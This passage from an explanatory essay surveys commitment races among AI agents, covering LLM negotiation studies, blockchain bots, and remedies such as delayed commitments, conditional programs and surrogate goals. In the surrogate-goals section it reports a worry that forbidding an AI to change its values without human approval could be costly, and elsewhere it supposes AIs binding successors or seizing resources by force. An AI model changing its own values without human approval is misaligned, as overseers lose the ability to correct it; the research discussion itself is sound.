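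The choice of task may matter too. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had agents choose between software tools with identical descriptions. One model picked the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often, while Claude favoured the second. In both experiments the agents saw all the options at once, so speed brought no reward, and the results cannot show whether newer agents would wait for a second offer.

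Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up from 2026, tested agents that negotiate purchases and arrange meetings for a user. Frontier models usually completed the task but often got less for the user than they could have. This suggests that agents still settle too easily, though not necessarily that they favour whoever is fastest.

### Who gains by moving first in a negotiation?

Several experiments have found that opening offers strongly affect language models. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents bargained over a camera. An opening price of $550 generally led to a higher final price than one of $520, and the average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably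 use this to get better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

The first offer can also influence agents who have no need to match it. In the trading experiments in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the side that moved second made opening offers that clustered around the other side's first offer. The agents then improved on standing offers by the smallest possible amount, to keep as much profit as they could. Ethereum's bots raised their bids in a similar way in 2018, and the trading agents' behavior supports the simpler explanation that the bots were saving money rather than cooperating.

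The largest of these studies, however, found almost no advantage in going first. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models over a supply contract. In the main comparison, buyers received 54.1% of the gains when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second.

Bargaining theory would predict a small advantage for the first proposer, because an opening offer is not a commitment. The other side can reject it and make its own offer, so the first proposer gains only because a delayed deal is worth less. If a deal one round later is worth 90% as much to both sides, the standard model of alternating offers gives the first proposer 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 52.6%, and the other side 47.4%. The experiments with strong effects probably show that models are easily influenced by the first number they see, even though they could refuse it.

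Liang and Xu found that patience mattered far more. They told both agents how much each would lose from delay. Buyers received 70.9% of the gains when they were much more patient than the seller, and 40.2% when they were much less patient. The main factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

An owner can instruct an agent to be more or less patient, regardless of how much delay actually harms the owner. Such an instruction could serve as a commitment, like the bet Schelling's buyer made. But the other side would have to know about the instruction and believe the owner could not change it. The researchers supplied that knowledge in the experiment. Real negotiators would need some way to prove what they had told their agents.

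*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) comes closer to Kokotajlo's problem, because its agents negotiated contracts before they played a board game. The agent that opened the negotiation got about 60% of the points when a contract divided points, even on boards that gave it no built-in advantage, but contracts that divided tiles split them nearly evenly. The same player always opened, so the 60% may partly reflect something else about that player's role.

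In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents did better when they did not know the other side's limit. Without that knowledge, they opened with a demand beyond the limit in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when they knew it. They conceded more afterwards but still finished ahead. The paper compares this ignorance to a commitment, citing Schelling's view that weakness in bargaining can be a strength.

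This is a mild form of Kokotajlo's worry that an agent may do better by deciding before it learns about its rival. But these agents did not choose to be ignorant, and they could still back down. One smaller model did not show the effect. The most direct test of Kokotajlo's claims would let agents decide when to bind themselves irrevocably, with a serious loss to both if their commitments clash. None of these experiments does that, and nobody appears to have published one that does.

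### Searchers that use language models

Language models are too slow to compete for an arbitrage in real time, so *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai et al., 2026) used them to write bots in advance. One agent coordinated three others, which wrote and repaired different parts of a bot. An ordinary program then tested each bot on a copy of the blockchain. On Ethereum, the system found five new variants of known strategies, which earned 1.02 to 15.97 times as much as the originals. It also adapted 11 strategies to other kinds of trading pool and moved some to other chains, all for less than $60 in model fees.

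The researchers tested the bots on historical blocks, where rivals could not respond. Profits in a live race could be much lower, especially if many searchers used the same tool. Cheaper bots would also make the race easier to enter, which would tend to raise total spending on it.

The design does show that an agent under time pressure does not always have to choose between deciding well and deciding quickly. The model thinks beforehand and produces a rule, which a fast program then applies. This works as long as the rule's author anticipated the situation. Arbitrage suits this approach because the same few situations recur.

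AI agents can also be the targets of a race. According to *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026), an agent whose actions follow predictably from public data is easy to frontrun, and it can protect itself by acting more randomly, though this reduces its profit somewhat. The paper describes the interaction between AI agents and MEV as unexplored. Blockchain data is of limited help in studying it, because the data shows what a bot did but not whether a language model wrote the bot.

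### A delay before commitments bind

The first of the three main remedies for commitment races is a protocol called Boomerang. It imagines a driver in Chicken who throws out the steering wheel, but whose wheel comes back a little later, so that the driver has one last chance to catch it. Agents register their commitments on a shared system, such as Ethereum, under three rules:

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed time, which nobody can shorten.
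2. Before that time ends, the agent decides whether to keep or cancel its commitment, and publishes only a hash of the decision. It reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent's decision can depend on another agent's only if its own commitment becomes binding later.

Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, the one who swerves gets −20, and each gets −100 if they crash. Alice commits to going straight one second into the game. Bob has not seen this and makes the same commitment a second later. Normally they would crash. Under Boomerang, they have a minute to discover the clash, and both can see that Alice was first. Bob can decide to cancel if Alice does not. Alice cannot do the same, because her commitment binds before his. She therefore goes straight and Bob swerves.

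A fourth rule lets Alice agree to wait for Bob's decision if he offers her something better. For example, both could stop, with Bob declaring Alice the winner and paying her 1. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20.

The nearest counterpart on blockchains is commit-reveal, which also uses hashes to hide decisions until a deadline. Boomerang hides them for a different reason, to keep agents from racing to prove early that they won't back down. The second rule discourages such early proof, but Alice could get around it by announcing her decision and paying a trusted intermediary to prepare the hash. Bob might believe her because of the intermediary's reputation, even though he had no proof that would let him cancel her commitment.

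Boomerang prevents the crash, but agents still race to commit first. In the example, committing one second earlier raises Alice's payoff from −20 to 10, so she would still have reason to pay for a faster connection. Unlike LUCID, which penalises senders who stay silent, Boomerang's basic rules don't penalise cancelling, so an agent could register many tentative commitments and keep whichever turned out best.

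The protocol also assumes that agents will use it. An agent that can bind itself privately and instantly has little reason to accept a minute's delay, unless others ignore or punish commitments made elsewhere. The protocol's designer considered this the hardest part of the proposal.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's

A conditional commitment lets an agent promise one action if its rival has made a suitable commitment and another if its rival has not. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

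Now suppose each agent hands the choice to a program that can read the other's program. Agent A submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If B submits the same program, both get 3. If B submits one that never cooperates, A's program doesn't cooperate either, and both get 1, so B has no reason to cheat. This only works if each side can verify that the program it reads is the one that will run. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended this work to agents that have private information and can commit to disclose it on certain conditions.

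The blockchain counterpart is the conditional transaction in the division of 100, which relies on the ledger to establish who committed first. Without an agreed order, two agents that have each promised to give way to an earlier commitment may not know which of them should give way. Exact copies avoid this problem, but the two sides have to agree on the same program. Two copies of one AI system may do this easily, while rivals from different companies may find it hard, particularly if they disagree about what is fair.

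AIs also have a reason not to make their commitments conditional. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, gave an example in an April 2026 agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that knows of this promise can safely demand 60%, so each AI may decide it is better off with an unconditional demand.

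### Making conflict less costly

A safe Pareto improvement, an idea developed by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2022, changes how agents bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents can still make incompatible demands. The usual approach is to reduce the damage from a conflict while each side bargains as if the damage were the same.

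Suppose A demands 50 out of 100 and B demands 80. Neither backs down, and the fight destroys everything. Each agent could instead use what the Center calls a renegotiation program. It makes the same demand, but if the demands clash and the other agent has a similar program, it proposes a less destructive outcome and accepts it if the two proposals match. Under a version by DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), neither agent is worse off than if it had fully conceded. A would have got 20 by conceding and B would have got 50, so they could settle for at least those amounts. They need a way to choose the same fallback, but they don't need to agree on what division would be fair.

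Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's factory unless A pays. Beforehand, A could train itself to care just as much about a worthless token, and to pay just as often when B threatens the token. If the token is easier for B to destroy than the factory, B should prefer to threaten the token. A still pays just as often, but if it refuses and B carries out the threat, B destroys the token and not the factory.

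The weakness of safe Pareto improvements is that making conflict less harmful may encourage agents to demand more. The table uses the earlier example in which two agents divide 100 and each can lock in a demand for 70. It shows what happens if a safe Pareto improvement gives each agent 30 after a clash, the same amount an agent gets by conceding.

| | Each gets after a clash | How often each locks in | Average payoff to each |
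|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 40% | 42 |
| Safeguard, behaviour unchanged | 30 | 40% | 46.8 |
| Safeguard, agents respond to it | 30 | 100% | 30 |

With the safeguard, locking in is never worse for an agent than staying flexible, and it is better if the other agent is flexible. If both agents always lock in for this reason, they do worse than they did without any protection.

The Center recognises this danger, which economists call moral hazard. It expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining does not encourage the other side to raise its demands, and it has proposed two versions of that condition. One requires that an agent's demands not depend on whether the other side takes part, and the stricter one requires that they not depend on whether the agent expects the other side to take part. It is not yet known which version agents would insist on, and either might be hard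 to verify because it concerns what a rival would have demanded in other circumstances.

The nearest blockchain counterparts are all-or-nothing execution and revert protection, which make failed attempts cheaper. Bots on low-fee chains responded to cheap failure by making many more attempts, which gives some support to the worry about moral hazard. The evidence is indirect because the bots were not bargaining with anyone, but it shows how easily changes in behaviour can cancel out the savings.

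Timing is another difficulty, because surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. The Center also worries that developers could rule them out by accident. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal when no human could be reached. Waiting can therefore be risky, because the agent may lose the chance to make a helpful commitment.

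### What is left without a ledger?

Bots cannot ignore the ledger, because the trading pools they want to exploit are on it, but an AI system that binds itself by rewriting its own code needs no one's permission. Boomerang and conditional transactions could still work if the shared system controls what the agents are competing for, such as money in a smart contract, because the contract can refuse any claim that breaks the rules. They offer much less protection if the agents are competing for land or computing equipment that they could seize by force.

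Information also arrives later without a ledger. Suppose two agents each make an incompatible commitment at a random moment during a 100-hour period, and each would have held back if it had already verified the other's. If verification takes 24 hours, the chance that they clash is

1 − (1 − 24/100)² ≈ 42%

If verification takes one hour, the chance of a clash is about 2%, so faster verification could prevent many accidental clashes. But the agents may still clash if both rush to commit in the first hour. Faster verification also would not help agents that never communicate, which were Kokotajlo's particular concern.

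The third missing feature is the chance to recover from failure. A bot that loses a race can try again in the next block, whereas two AI systems that carry out serious threats may be unable to undo the damage. Of these remedies, only safe Pareto improvements are designed for use after demands have clashed. They need no agreed order, but both agents must have prepared for a clash and be able to trust each other's preparations.

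Finally, searchers played the same game against each other thousands of times, and those who bid badly lost money. The people who designed the rules also learned from failure, as when Arbitrum replaced Timeboost after 17 months. A conflict between very powerful AI systems might happen only once, but the situation of everyday commercial agents is much closer to that of the bots. Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses language-model agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. With so many small negotiations, companies could compare different rules and correct mistakes before much harm was done.

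### Would capable agents avoid these races?

Some people think that sufficiently capable agents would not need any of these remedies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, argued in an exchange with Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to a rival's commitment. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one of them considers $5 each to be fair. If the other demands $6, the first should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings in, on average, slightly less than

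$6 × 5/6 = $5

so the rival would have done better to ask for $5. Committing to the demand earlier does not change this.

The rule also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If the rival sincerely believes that $6 is fair, the two fail to reach a deal only about one time in six, which is much better than the war Kokotajlo imagined between two AGIs with different standards of fairness. But an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule gets about $3.33 on average when it faces the $6 demand, while one that always accepted would get $4. Giving up that money makes sense only if it discourages such demands.

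Kokotajlo largely agreed that a rational agent would handle these cases well. He had limited his claim to agents that look only at expected consequences, which excludes an agent that turns down $4 to discourage unfair demands. He worried that the AI systems people build might be less sensible. Standard theories of rational choice are consequentialist in his sense, and they work well enough when an agent has no rivals. An AI might therefore act on them early in its development and be caught in a race before it learned better. He was still fairly optimistic, because he expected most agents to have some defences against exploitation, learned from history or from other agents, which would make bullying less worthwhile. Another participant replied that people often give in to threats, and that AI systems that learn from people might do the same.

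DiGiovanni raised a more basic objection. Yudkowsky's rule works by giving the rival a reason to lower its demand, but the rival may have reasoned in the same way. It may have decided that compromising with agents who refuse would weaken its bargaining position, and so committed to demanding $6 whatever happens. Each side then relies on the other to adapt. Such a rival need not be foolish, because the commitment may have looked profitable when the rival made it. Yudkowsky acknowledged a structural problem here that he did not know how to solve. He said he had been describing what a solution should look like, and did not claim to have derived one.

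Martín Soto, another researcher on the problem, argued that no general rule can remove the trade-off. An agent that always best responds to what it learns about others is easy to exploit. One that fixes its policy in advance keeps its bargaining power but has to rely on its initial beliefs, which will leave out a great deal in a complicated world. One reply was that an agent could stand firm often enough to make bullies regret their commitments. Soto answered that a bully might then punish agents whose idea of fairness is too far from its own. He thinks practical improvements are possible, but that how well they work depends on what agents initially believe about each other.

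The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) took the optimistic side (ASI means artificial superintelligence). Its author argued that agents have no need to hurry. An agent must commit before it looks at its rival's commitment, but it can think for as long as it likes before looking. To prevent a disaster if the two demands overlap, each agent should also commit to graded penalties. If both demand a share d of a pie, each first destroys whatever the other takes beyond 100 − d. It then destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of d. Each agent's final share x satisfies

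x = (100 − d) − ½(d − x), so x = 200 − 3d

If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, so a small overlap does little harm. If both demand 60%, each gets only 20%, and if both demand about 67%, neither gets anything.

The author soon lost confidence in this solution. On 13 April 2025 he still gave it a 75% chance of working, but doubted whether an agent could think clearly about its own commitment without accidentally imagining its rival's. Three days later he described what might be a fatal flaw. An agent might give way to any rival that made an extreme demand without knowing the agent would yield, because this exception seems safe when it cannot encourage a rival that does not know about it. If agents generally make this exception, those that commit early, without knowing how their rivals will respond, will win, and the race begins again. He still thought that graded penalties might keep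 a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

DiGiovanni has argued that even if highly capable agents would avoid commitment races, their predecessors might not. Developers or early AI systems could make poor bargaining commitments that later systems could not reverse, and skill at other tasks does not guarantee skill at bargaining. The negotiation experiments by Cosentino and colleagues give some support to that last point, since the agents they tested understood what the other side wanted but could not reliably use that knowledge to get a better deal.
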